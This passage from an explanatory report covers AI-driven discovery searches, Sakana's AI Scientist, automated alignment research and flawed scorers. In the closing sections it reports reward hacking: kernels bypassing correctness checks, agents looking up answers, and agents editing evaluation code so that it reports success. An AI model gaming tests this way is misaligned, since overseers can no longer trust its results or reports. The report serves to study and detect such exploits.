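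By this measure, the genetic algorithm that edited programs beat every search with a language model, and it evaluated the fewest codes. The three larger models scored less than half as much as the genetic algorithm with a similar number of evaluations. They also did no better than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, though Flash evaluated far more codes.

But none of the winning codes could correct even one error, because their distances were at most 2. The language models found codes with distances up to 12. On a combined measure, kd²/n, their best code scored 12.0, while neither genetic algorithm got above 4.0. That best code was two copies of a known code side by side. The best new code from the same searches scored 8.0, still twice the genetic algorithms' best.

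This does not prove that language models understand what makes a code good, and Cruz-Benito and colleagues are rightly careful not to claim that it does. The genetic algorithm that edited programs received no information about distance, so it could not select for it. The language models were given that information, though it was often far too optimistic, along with background on the mathematics of these codes.

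People also deserve some of the credit. In the first three of IBM's five searches, the only codes with a distance of 6 or more came from a family with one pattern of variables, and the starting program, which people wrote, already contained that pattern. The models extended it and found new members of the family, but they didn't have to discover the pattern itself.

Gemini 3 Flash did discover a different strategy. After seeing which code had the largest k, it began generating codes whose two defining polynomials each use only one variable. This gave the largest single gain in its run, and mechanical edits could hardly have produced the idea. Mathematicians already knew this type of code, but the prompt didn't mention the theory behind it. But these codes never have a distance above 4. The model had noticed a real pattern and used it to improve a score that didn't measure what the researchers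 wanted.

So the experiment doesn't show how much a language model adds. Measuring that would require giving both methods the same starting program, the same information about distance and the same budget. For matrix multiplication, conventional numerical methods had already come close to AlphaEvolve's result or matched it, which is another reason to include a search without a language model in any such comparison.

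### Training the model during the search

None of the systems discussed so far change the model's weights. TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) trains the model during the search, using the scores of the model's own proposals. Beck and colleagues report that TTT-Discover, running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, lowered the bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem to 0.380876. That is lower than the bounds from AlphaEvolve and Hill Sampling.

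TTT-Discover changes the model's weights, so strictly speaking its results don't show latent ability. But METR's fine-tuning of GPT-4o used some training examples from stronger models, while TTT-Discover learns only from the model's own attempts and the scorer's feedback. A search with frozen weights uses the same information but stores what it finds in the prompt instead of in the weights.

Hill Sampling's results suggest that most of TTT-Discover's improvement didn't require training. The record before AlphaEvolve was 0.380927, and TTT-Discover lowered it by 0.000051. Hill Sampling reached 0.380882, about 88% of that improvement, using gpt-oss-20b, a model about a sixth the size, without changing its weights. The two systems had different budgets and prompts, so the remaining 12% can't be attributed to training.

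Beck and colleagues also tested training directly, with a method called *evolution strategies*. It makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores their proposals, and moves the weights towards the copies that did well. On circle packing, this raised the average score but lowered the best one, because the model learned to write decent programs more reliably but became less likely to write an exceptional one. Setting the learning rate to zero, so that the copies still varied but the model learned nothing, produced better discoveries. Ordinary sampling from the unaltered model did better still.

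This shows that training during a search doesn't automatically help, because training usually aims to improve the average attempt and a discovery depends on the best one. TTT-Discover's training may still have helped, since it uses a different method on a larger model. Separating the effect of training from that of search would require giving the frozen gpt-oss-120b the same number of attempts and a search as good as Hill Sampling.

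For safety, whether a discovery is credited to the model matters less than who can run the search. A developer can train its own model on a problem, and so can anyone who has downloaded an open one. If such training makes a model capable of a dangerous discovery, the developer needs to know, even if the ability wasn't strictly latent beforehand. Outsiders who can only send prompts can't train the model, so the frozen model is the right one to test when assessing what they could do.

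### What this implies about the model

The success of simple search strengthens the case for crediting the model. When independent sampling matches ShinkaEvolve, the model has written a complete solution in response to a single prompt, with no selection among intermediate attempts. The chance of at least one success in k samples is then 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the model's success rate on that problem and can be estimated in the usual way. People still wrote the prompt and the scorer, but the result can't be credited to a complicated search procedure.

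The same evidence makes the discoveries less impressive. A model with 24 billion parameters improved on AlphaEvolve's bound for the Erdős problem, so a developer whose much larger model does the same learns very little about what sets that model apart. The comparison between cheap and expensive models on Nikodym sets is more informative, because the stronger model found constructions that the weaker one couldn't.

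The main reason to doubt that a discovery belongs to the model is that people chose the search space. In the uncertainty problem, the choice of polynomials mattered far more than anything the models did afterwards. How much this matters for AI research depends on the task. An engineer can set up a search for a faster kernel without knowing what the answer will look like, because running time is an obvious measure and many different programs can be compared on it. It is much harder to decide which question about training or model behaviour is worth an experiment, and what result would count as progress. A model that can only search where people tell it to could still take over a good deal of optimisation work, but researchers would have to keep supplying the problems.

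## The AI Scientist and other attempts at whole research projects

In the searches described so far, people supplied the problem, but Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, designed the AI Scientist to find its own within a broad machine-learning topic. The system proposes a research question, runs experiments and writes a paper about the results. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, describes the system. In 2025, reviewers at a machine-learning workshop scored one of its papers highly enough for acceptance, and people often cite this as evidence that AI can carry out a whole research project.

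### From idea to manuscript

The AI Scientist uses existing language models and works in six stages:

1. **Ideas.** A model adds research ideas to a growing archive. Each idea has a title, a hypothesis and a plan for testing it.
2. **Literature check.** The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
3. **Code and experiments.** The system writes code, runs it, tries to fix any errors and keeps notes on the results.
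4. **Figures.** It plots the results. In the newer version, a model that can read images criticises the plots.
5. **Manuscript.** A model fills in a blank conference template from the notes and plots, and searches for papers to cite.
6. **Review.** A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, writes five reviews using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It then combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

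The first version of The AI Scientist, released in August 2024, needed a human-written template of working code that reproduced a simple experiment, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare. The system modified this code in up to five successive experiments.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a longer version of the Nature paper, put the cost at $10 to $15 per template-based paper. That figure appears to exclude the cost of chip time. Each run started from about 50 ideas and took around 12 hours on eight H100s, or 96 chip-hours. Yet a run with the cheap model DeepSeek Coder cost only about $10 in total, far less than that much H100 time would cost.

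### A tree of experiments

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the template and replaced the fixed sequence of experiments with a tree search. Each node is one experiment, with its plan, code, results and figures, and several nodes run at once. If the code crashes or the figures are unclear, the system marks the node as faulty and tries to repair it. Otherwise, it can create a child node that improves on the experiment.

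The search has four stages. For the workshop papers, the system could use up to 21 nodes to get a basic prototype working, 12 to tune settings such as the learning rate, 12 for the main experiments and 12 for ablations. That makes a maximum of 57 nodes, each with a one-hour limit. A paper took from several hours to 15 hours.

Unlike AlphaEvolve, the AI Scientist has no scorer that can rate an experiment numerically, so its search depends on a language model's judgement of which experiments are promising. The model examines each node's measurements, training behaviour and plots, and selects one node to develop further. At the end of each stage, a model also selects the node from which the next stage will start.

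### What people still did

People gave the system the workshop's theme and told it how to write a paper in the workshop's format. They also selected from its output at every stage. The table shows how many candidates they had for each of the three papers they submitted.

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation (accepted) | 25 | 8 | 24 |
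| Label noise | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The team first looked for ideas that fitted the workshop and seemed feasible. It then discarded experiments whose code had errors or didn't test the stated hypothesis, and finally discarded write-ups with broken citations, missing figures or the wrong length. If all eight attempts at the accepted paper's idea used their full allowance, they took 456 nodes in total. For the pest detection paper, people also chose the datasets and changed the prompt to steer the system towards practical applications.

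Nobody edited the papers. Yamada and colleagues argue that the selection only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same three papers among many others. But somebody would still have had to find them. If the system had made eight attempts at each of the 25 ideas and written 24 papers about each attempt, the accepted paper would have been one of 4,800.

UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), a press release from the university where several of the researchers work, claims that the system does all this "without the assistance of humans". The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* more accurately reports that people provided the topic and chose the most promising papers, but it leaves out the earlier selection of ideas and experiments.

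### The workshop test

The team submitted the papers to a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones, and could decline to review such papers.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned to do with any accepted paper. The team also reviewed the three papers itself and judged none of them good enough for the main conference.

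The successful paper is about compositional generalisation, a network's ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The AI Scientist proposed penalising a network when its internal representations of successive inputs differed too much. In tests on simple arithmetic expressions, the penalty didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. The workshop invites papers about ideas that failed, so an automated system can get a paper accepted there more easily than at most venues.

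The reviewers liked the clear negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the method should have worked. The team later found a more serious problem in the code, which a reviewer who read only the manuscript could hardly have noticed. About 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, because the program had generated both sets at random without checking for duplicates. The experiment was meant to measure how well the network handled unfamiliar expressions, so this overlap could have hidden a real benefit of the penalty, and even the negative result is in doubt.

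Two other companies ran similar tests at about the same time. According to Yamada and colleagues, people edited and partly wrote the papers from Autoscience's system, Carl, and steered the experiments of Intology's system, Zochi. Yamada and colleagues are competitors, but if their description is accurate, neither test measured what a system can do by itself as well as theirs did.

### What one acceptance in three establishes

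The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions. Three average papers would therefore yield about two acceptances. The chance of getting one or none is

0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216

or about 22%. The AI Scientist did slightly worse than three average submissions would be expected to do, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

A much weaker system could also have gotten one of three papers accepted by luck. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of three would be accepted 27% of the time. At 95% confidence, one acceptance in three is compatible with any acceptance rate between about 1% and 91%.

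The test therefore can't show how often the system produces acceptable work. It does show that, at least once, the AI Scientist and the people selecting its output produced a paper that reviewers thought worth presenting at a workshop. This would have been remarkable a few years earlier, especially since an automated system chose the hypothesis and did all the coding and writing. But workshop peer review is a weak check on whether a result is true, and this paper's central experiment was flawed.

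### Better models and more experiments

Three papers are far too few to compare versions of the system, so Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to score many more. They ran the AI Scientist with models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer models produced papers that scored higher. Release date explained about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). With the most recent models, the average paper scored close to the borderline for workshop acceptance.

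Sakana AI calls this a "clear scaling law", which is an overstatement. The evidence is a correlation with release date, based on three to six papers for each model and type of system. No one can use it to predict how much a given increase in model size or training would improve the papers.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues varied the number of nodes in the last two stages of the tree search from 4 to 32. Average scores rose with the number of nodes, but the total increase was less than about one point on a ten-point scale.

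This result is also less precise than it appears. Each average comes from 30 scores, but these are five reviews of each of six papers, and the six papers cover only three ideas. Five reviews of one paper provide less information than reviews of five different papers. If the scores differ mainly because the papers differ, the margin of error is about √5, or 2.2, times as large as it would be with 30 independent scores.

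The three ideas were the same at every budget, so the results show that running more experiments on an idea leads to a higher-scoring paper, but not that a larger budget leads to better ideas. A longer search also gives the system more results to report. The Automated Reviewer has access only to the finished manuscript, so it may score a fuller paper higher even if the experiments are no more reliable.

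### How far to trust the Automated Reviewer

All the results of those two experiments depend on the Automated Reviewer, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini. Lu and colleagues tested it on papers submitted to ICLR, comparing its decisions with the conference's. Their human benchmark was a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. They treat one committee's decisions as correct, and the table shows how well the other's matched them.

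| Measure | Second human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Accepted papers wrongly rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Rejected papers wrongly accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rate on papers the conference accepted and the success rate on papers it rejected. A coin toss would score 50%. The 2025 papers are the fairer test because the decisions on them can't have been in o4-mini's training data.

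Sakana AI says that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance". Its balanced accuracy is comparable, but it makes the opposite kind of mistake. Human committees rejected about half of the papers that another committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected. Wrongly accepting papers is the worse mistake when filtering the output of an automated system. If a system writes 100 papers and five deserve acceptance, a reviewer with the 2025 error rates would pass about four of the good papers and 49 of the bad ones.

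The reviewer has a higher F1 score than people do. This score combines the share of accepted papers a reviewer finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct, and it depends on the proportion of papers that deserve acceptance. The conference accepted about 44% of the 2025 papers in the sample, compared with 27% in the NeurIPS experiment. Accepting every 2025 paper without reading it would give an F1 score of about 0.61, also well above the human score of 0.49, so the reviewer's higher score isn't evidence of better judgement.

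The reviewer's standards also depend heavily on its prompt. In a smaller test, Yamada and colleagues told it to reject papers when uncertain. The share of bad papers it accepted fell from 45% to 18%, but the share of good papers it rejected rose from 15% to 41%. With its usual prompt, the reviewer rated all three workshop submissions below the acceptance threshold. After the team adjusted the prompt for a workshop, the reviewer accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had favoured. That is encouraging, but choosing one of the three at random would give the same result a third of the time.

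A more basic worry is that the tests used conference submissions, presumably written mostly by people. In human-written papers, clear writing and careful experiments often go together because both take effort and skill, but a language model can write fluently about a failed experiment. One AI Scientist paper described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better. It also named the wrong type of chip. Yamada and colleagues found that the Automated Reviewer raised sensible points about this paper but only partly identified its real weaknesses.

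The models that write and review the papers may also miss the same flaws. In the newer version, OpenAI models propose the ideas, write the manuscripts and review them. If they all accept the same kind of weak argument, five reviews from one model will repeat the mistake. The published tests don't measure whether the reviewer favours papers by language models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

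The reviewer can probably detect large differences in quality. It gave papers written with Llama 3.1 405B average scores between 1.1 and 1.3, and papers written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 2.9 and 3.4. Smaller differences in its scores are less reliable. The team ranked GPT-4o second after reading the papers, but the reviewer's averages put it slightly behind DeepSeek Coder on two of the three templates. The upward trend across model generations is therefore believable, but human readers would need to confirm a half-point difference between two search budgets.

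### An independent test

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the first version of the system using GPT-4o. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They had expected a prompt to be enough, but they also had to write a template and provide two starting ideas.

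The AI Scientist started with two ideas, proposed ten more, and labelled all 12 as novel. Several were well known, including one of the starting ideas and micro-batching, a standard way of splitting up training data. Beel and colleagues blame the literature check, which matched keywords without comparing the ideas in any depth.

Five of the 12 experiments never ran because of coding errors. Some of the others ran but didn't test what they should have. One was supposed to compare a way of evaluating models with 2, 3, 4 or 5 rounds of testing against the standard method, but the code used two rounds every time and never reran the standard method. The system still reported that the new method was more accurate, which is impossible because the new method is designed to save energy and can't improve accuracy.

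Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The system's own reviewer rejected all seven, but it missed the most serious errors. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, even though a conference had accepted five of them. The choice of model may explain this, because in Yamada and colleagues' tests a reviewer running GPT-4o rejected 88% of the papers the conference had accepted.

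Beel and colleagues compare the output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were still impressed that each paper required only about $6 in model calls and 3.5 hours of human work. They estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to produce something similar.

These results come from one old model, one small dataset and one template prepared by a bachelor's student with basic knowledge of machine learning. The newer version has better models and a larger search, and would probably make fewer coding errors. It's less clear that it would notice an impossible result, since the workshop paper also had a basic flaw in its experiment.

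### Questions from unpublished papers

The AI Scientist could choose questions that were easy to work on, and people could discard its failures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) removed the first advantage by giving AI agents the central research question of a strong paper. The paper was still unpublished, so the answer couldn't be in the training data. The researchers who wrote that paper then graded the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

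Kirgis and colleagues ran two tests, both based on papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and they completed all the engineering without help. But they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the papers' authors "unambiguously rejected" the result in both cases. One recurring problem was the agents' poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish.

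Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. With no successes in two attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 78%. The graders also presumably knew that they were reading an agent's work, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. How the agents failed is still informative, because they had working experiments and didn't turn them into an answer. A better scaffold or a larger budget might have solved the problem if the code had crashed or the money had run out.

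The shadow evaluations set a much higher standard than the ICLR workshop, so the two results don't contradict each other. An agent can write a competent paper about a minor question of its own choosing and still fail on a question that experts consider important. Kirgis and colleagues have a good reason for using the original authors as judges. They consider ordinary peer review overstretched and inconsistent, and the original authors had already spent a long time on the same problem.

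### Alignment research with measurable targets

A month later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported much better results on a different kind of research. The project, part of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, looked at ten ways a model can behave badly, including deceiving users, flattering them, and giving in to prompts that try to break its safeguards.

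Public benchmarks already measure these failures. The agents proposed training methods and data, trained a model with them, checked its scores and tried again. They had to raise the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while mostly preserving its general abilities.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results make it less likely that the methods suit only the benchmarks that guided the search, though the tests can't cover every situation a model might face.

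For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

Much of the agents' lead may come from feedback, as it did when DeepSeek-R1 revised its kernels, so the comparison doesn't show that they had better ideas. The agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, but *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the paper with a more cautious title, describes the human methods as one-shot, which suggests that the researchers couldn't. A fairer test of ideas would compare the researchers' methods with each agent's first proposal, or let both sides test the same number of methods.

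Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve their results either. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need expert guidance on such problems. It may also mean that the starting point matters little once a search has enough reliable feedback. AlphaEvolve did benefit from expert hints, so the finding may not apply to problems where good solutions are harder to reach.

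Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier given agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they report that those agents also outperformed human researchers.

### Search without a cheap scorer

Agents in both the shadow evaluations and the alignment project could write code and run experiments. The most important difference was probably that the alignment agents could quickly find out whether an idea had worked. The two projects also used different tasks, budgets and judges, so comparing them doesn't prove this. But the explanation fits the earlier evidence from kernels and mathematics, where search worked best with an exact, graded scorer.

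How much would search help with a poor scorer? Suppose the quality of a system's papers follows a bell curve, and so do the scores they receive. Let r be the correlation between score and quality, where 1 means a perfect scorer and 0 a useless one. Among k papers, the expected quality of the one with the highest score is

r × (expected best of k with a perfect scorer)

The Automated Reviewer's error rates on the 2025 papers imply a correlation of about 0.5 with the conference's decisions. With a perfect scorer, the top-ranked paper out of 1,000 should be 3.2 standard deviations above the average. With that correlation, the reviewer's top-ranked paper should be only 1.6 standard deviations above it. A perfect scorer would do as well with about a dozen papers.

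So search still helps when the scorer is poor, but most of the extra attempts are wasted. Even this estimate is optimistic for AI-written papers, because it assumes the reviewer's mistakes are random. If the reviewer consistently overrates one type of flawed paper, a longer search will produce more of that type, and the top-ranked paper will probably be one of them.

The parts of research that Beel et al. and Kirgis et al. found weakest are also the hardest to score. A literature search can show that an idea is old, but finding no match doesn't prove that it's new. Repeating an experiment with different random seeds, as the AI Scientist does, shows whether a result is stable but not whether the explanation is right, because an experiment that tests the wrong thing can give the same answer every time. The value of a research question may not become clear for years.

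People can judge these things better, but their time is expensive. If an expert needs three hours to assess a paper and costs $100 an hour, a search that produces a thousand papers would cost $6,000 to $15,000 in model calls and $300,000 to judge. The AI Scientist reduced this cost by discarding weak ideas early and checking for obvious defects. Those checks caught crashed code and missing figures but missed contaminated test data in a paper that reached the workshop.

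People had done the difficult part of the alignment project beforehand. They had decided that deception and flattery were worth studying, and had built benchmarks that measured each with a number. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that important parts of alignment research can't be reduced to such a number. The main risk it describes is that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leading developers to wrongly believe a model is safe. This could happen even if the agents were honestly trying to help.

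None of this proves that the models lack research judgement. They might have good ideas among hundreds of bad ones and be unable to tell which are good, or they might have no good ideas at all. A larger shadow evaluation could show which explanation is right. Agents would answer each question many times and rank their own answers, and the original authors would grade all of them. If the authors accepted some answers that the agents had ranked low, the agents' main weakness would be choosing among their answers, and a better scorer could bring out an ability the models already have. If the authors rejected every answer, more search with the same models would probably be a waste of money.

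## False discoveries and exploited scorers

A search keeps whatever scores highest, including candidates that score highly by mistake. Sometimes a flaw in the scorer gives a worthless candidate a high score. In other cases the scorer works but its measurements are noisy, and the top candidate is there by luck. Longer searches make both problems worse.

Suppose one proposal in 5,000 triggers a flaw in the scorer. A test with ten attempts has a 0.2% chance of running into it, while a search with 5,000 attempts has a 63% chance. The flawed candidate will often rank first, since a fake result can score higher than any real one could, and an evolutionary search will then build on it.

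### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the same month as METR's kernel study, Sakana AI released a system that writes CUDA kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search that used four language models on 250 KernelBench tasks, at about $15 per kernel. Its kernels matched or beat standard PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those. On the project's website, Lange and colleagues reported far larger speedups for single operations, including 381x on instance normalisation and 147x on multiplying lower triangular matrices.

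Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speedups. With help from the Twitter user @main_horse, Sakana found that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code. The flaw let some kernels avoid the correctness check, so they could be fast without giving the right answer.

Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes the apology that Sakana issued within days. The company admitted that the system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and promised revised results. Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing answers from an earlier PyTorch run, so it knew that the search could exploit the benchmark, but it still missed another exploit.

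According to the amended report, kernels bypassed the check in "a small percentage of cases". Even a small percentage is enough to invalidate the most impressive claims, because a search for the fastest kernel selects those cases. In a separate experiment in the report, the best kernel for lower triangular matrices had a speedup of less than 5x.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the fake speedups were between 50x and 120x. If the average is an arithmetic mean, three fake speedups of 110x would account for the whole difference. These were new kernels, so the lower figure doesn't directly correct the February results.

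METR also found a fake result in its study, a kernel that was far too fast to be real. METR read the code and concluded that the kernel had probably reused the memory where the reference solution had just stored the right answer. METR removed it by hand, along with 17 solutions whose running time its method couldn't measure. Using a geometric mean also limited the effect a fake result could have. With 219 tasks, a fake speedup of 1,000x would raise the geometric mean by only about 3%, but it would add about 4.6 to an arithmetic mean.

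### Checks that stand in for the real condition

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their mathematical experiments with AlphaEvolve. It arose partly because their scorers sometimes checked a condition at only a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, a problem may require a function that is never negative, but a computer can't test every value of x.

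A scorer that tests only whole numbers would accept the function −sin²(πx), which is zero at every whole number and negative everywhere else. Testing every multiple of 0.001 doesn't solve the problem, because −sin²(1000πx) would pass that test.

IBM's search for quantum error-correcting codes had a similar weakness. Finding a code's distance exactly is hard in general, so the search used a heuristic that looks for small undetectable errors and reports the size of the smallest it finds. If the heuristic misses the smallest error, it overestimates the distance. Cruz-Benito and colleagues found overestimates of up to 12 times. Applying several methods lowered the estimates for 147 of 154 code representations.

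The search at first converged on codes whose two defining polynomials are identical, which always have a distance of 2. For one such code, with k = 32 logical qubits and n = 144 physical ones, the heuristic still gave a distance of d = 14 even after 1.5 million trials. That distance would give the code a score of about 44 on the combined measure kd²/n, but its true score is 0.9. A well-known code of the same length scores 12. An exact method found the error in under a second.

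### When the winner is only lucky

Noise can produce a false discovery even if the scorer has no flaw. Suppose a search produces 100 kernels that all take 10 milliseconds, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 milliseconds. The lowest of 100 measurements is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the kernel with that measurement will appear to take about 9.5 milliseconds. The researchers would report a 5% saving although all the kernels are equally fast. With 1,000 kernels, the apparent saving would be more than 6%.

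Timing the winning kernel again should give about 10 milliseconds, because the luck that got it selected doesn't affect the new measurement. Repeating the measurement doesn't help with a flawed scorer, because it can give the same wrong score every time.

Usually some candidates really are better than others. Let t be the standard deviation of their true quality and s that of the noise, and suppose that both follow a bell curve. On average, the share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is

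t² / (t² + s²)

If the real differences between candidates are as large as the noise in their scores, half of the top candidate's lead is real. If the noise is twice as large, only a fifth is. The problem can get worse late in a search, when the remaining candidates are all good and differ little.

Gideoni and colleagues saw this happen when automated systems designed scaffolds for AIME, an American mathematics competition. All the scaffolds used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Each system ran roughly 50 to 90 evaluations of candidate scaffolds on the 2024 questions, and the researchers then tested its best scaffold on the 2025 questions. For comparison, they used a plain majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

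All the automatically designed scaffolds did worse than the majority vote on the 2025 questions. Their accuracy was more than 10% lower than on the 2024 questions, while the majority vote's was about 5% lower. The newer questions were probably harder, but that can't explain why the scaffolds' scores on the 2024 questions also fell when Gideoni and colleagues evaluated them again, ten times each.

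The extra drop is about as large as luck would produce. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the noise to half a percentage point would take more than 60 evaluations of each question, instead of the usual three. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of evaluations, so with three it is about 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would appear about 5 points better than it is.

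### Counting attempts in which a model cheated

Exploited scorers now also affect evaluations of the most advanced models. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

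Running more attempts would not settle which figure is right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving it out assumes that cheating was equally common on tasks the model could and couldn't do. That seems unlikely if models tend to cheat when they are stuck.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects many other examples. Agents have found the answers to security challenges in blog posts, looked up a later version of the code they were supposed to fix, and changed the evaluation code so that it reported success.

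Faulty scoring can also hide ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug that made METR underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on its software tasks. On some benchmarks, tool-use errors account for at least half of the failed tasks. Low scores therefore need as much scrutiny as high scores that might reflect cheating.

### Whether an exploit is evidence of ability

A system can exploit a flawed scorer without understanding it, because selection among thousands of proposals can be enough to find the flaw. METR's impossibly fast kernel may have come from an ordinary programming mistake, since failing to fill in the output could have had the same effect. Searches without a language model also exploit scorers. IBM's genetic algorithms found high-capacity codes that couldn't correct a single error.

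Changing the evaluation code so that it reports success is much harder to do by accident. An agent has to find the code, work out how it assigns scores and make a change that doesn't break it. These are software and computer security skills, and they matter for safety because a model with them could corrupt the tests developers rely on.

An exploit is evidence of a different ability from the one the test was meant to measure. A kernel that avoids the correctness check doesn't show whether the model can write fast kernels, so it makes sense to treat the attempt as uninformative about kernel writing and record the exploit separately.

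Noticing what a measure really rewards is part of being a good researcher, but a good researcher would report a flaw in the measure instead of using it to claim a discovery. The searches gave no credit for reporting flaws, so their results can't show whether the models would have done so. An evaluator could directly test whether a model can notice flaws by showing it the scorer and asking what is wrong with it. A model that identifies the flaw in one attempt clearly has this ability without the help of search, and researchers could use it to repair scorers before starting an expensive search.

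### Checking results and what it costs

Exact verification is the strongest remedy. For the function that must never be negative, suppose a mathematician can prove that its slope is never steeper than L. If the scorer tests points a distance h apart and requires a value of at least Lh/2 at each, the function can't drop below zero in between. This requires an extra proof, and the stricter test will reject some valid functions that come close to zero. Exact methods can also be too slow. Cruz-Benito and colleagues couldn't certify the distance of every code in their catalogue, so they give only an upper limit for some.

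Comparing a kernel's claimed speed with the limits of the chip is a very easy check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices, which takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format used, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Any faster result comes from a measurement error or a cheat. This check catches only the most extreme cases, and a fake 2x speedup could easily pass.

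Testing on held-out inputs shows whether a result applies beyond the cases that guided the search. When Lange and colleagues changed the input sizes, their kernels for layer normalisation and a small linear layer lost some of their advantage, while a kernel for part of ResNet, an image model, kept it. The first two kernels' speedups were real, but claiming that the system had found a faster way to do layer normalisation would have been too broad. If researchers test many candidates on the held-out inputs and choose the winner, those inputs become part of the scorer, and the selection problem returns.

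Repeated measurement reduces noise, but it can be expensive. In the AIME experiment, evaluating one scaffold typically cost $1 to $10, and reducing the noise to half a point would have cost more than 20 times as much. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade, like AlphaEvolve's, that re-evaluates only the top 20% of candidates. They estimate that this costs half as much as testing every candidate thoroughly. With this method and a more robust way of comparing scores, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a ten-vote majority, which a person could write in a few lines.

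Kernel timings are easier to repeat. *The FM Agent* (2025) uses a stricter version of KernelBench, with 128 timing runs instead of 10, which should reduce random noise by a factor of about 3.6 if the runs are independent. This version also lowers the permitted numerical error from 0.01 to 0.0001, so fewer approximate answers can pass.

None of these checks will catch every exploit. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits, often harder to detect, appear after it fixes known ones. It therefore strongly recommends that people inspect any output with a high score. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes such an inspection of Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the reviewers started with the fastest kernel the archive listed as correct. If it gamed the test or only called PyTorch's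 own functions, they rejected it and moved on to the next.

Reading only the winning candidates saves money, but exploits are then caught only after the search is over. If an exploit appeared early, most of the later candidates may be variations on it, and the money spent on them is wasted. Checking candidates during the search avoids this, but the checks have to be inexpensive. Lange and colleagues used language models to screen kernels before running them, and the share of valid kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85% on the simpler operations. But the screening models were right only 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, so a kernel that passed could still be faulty.

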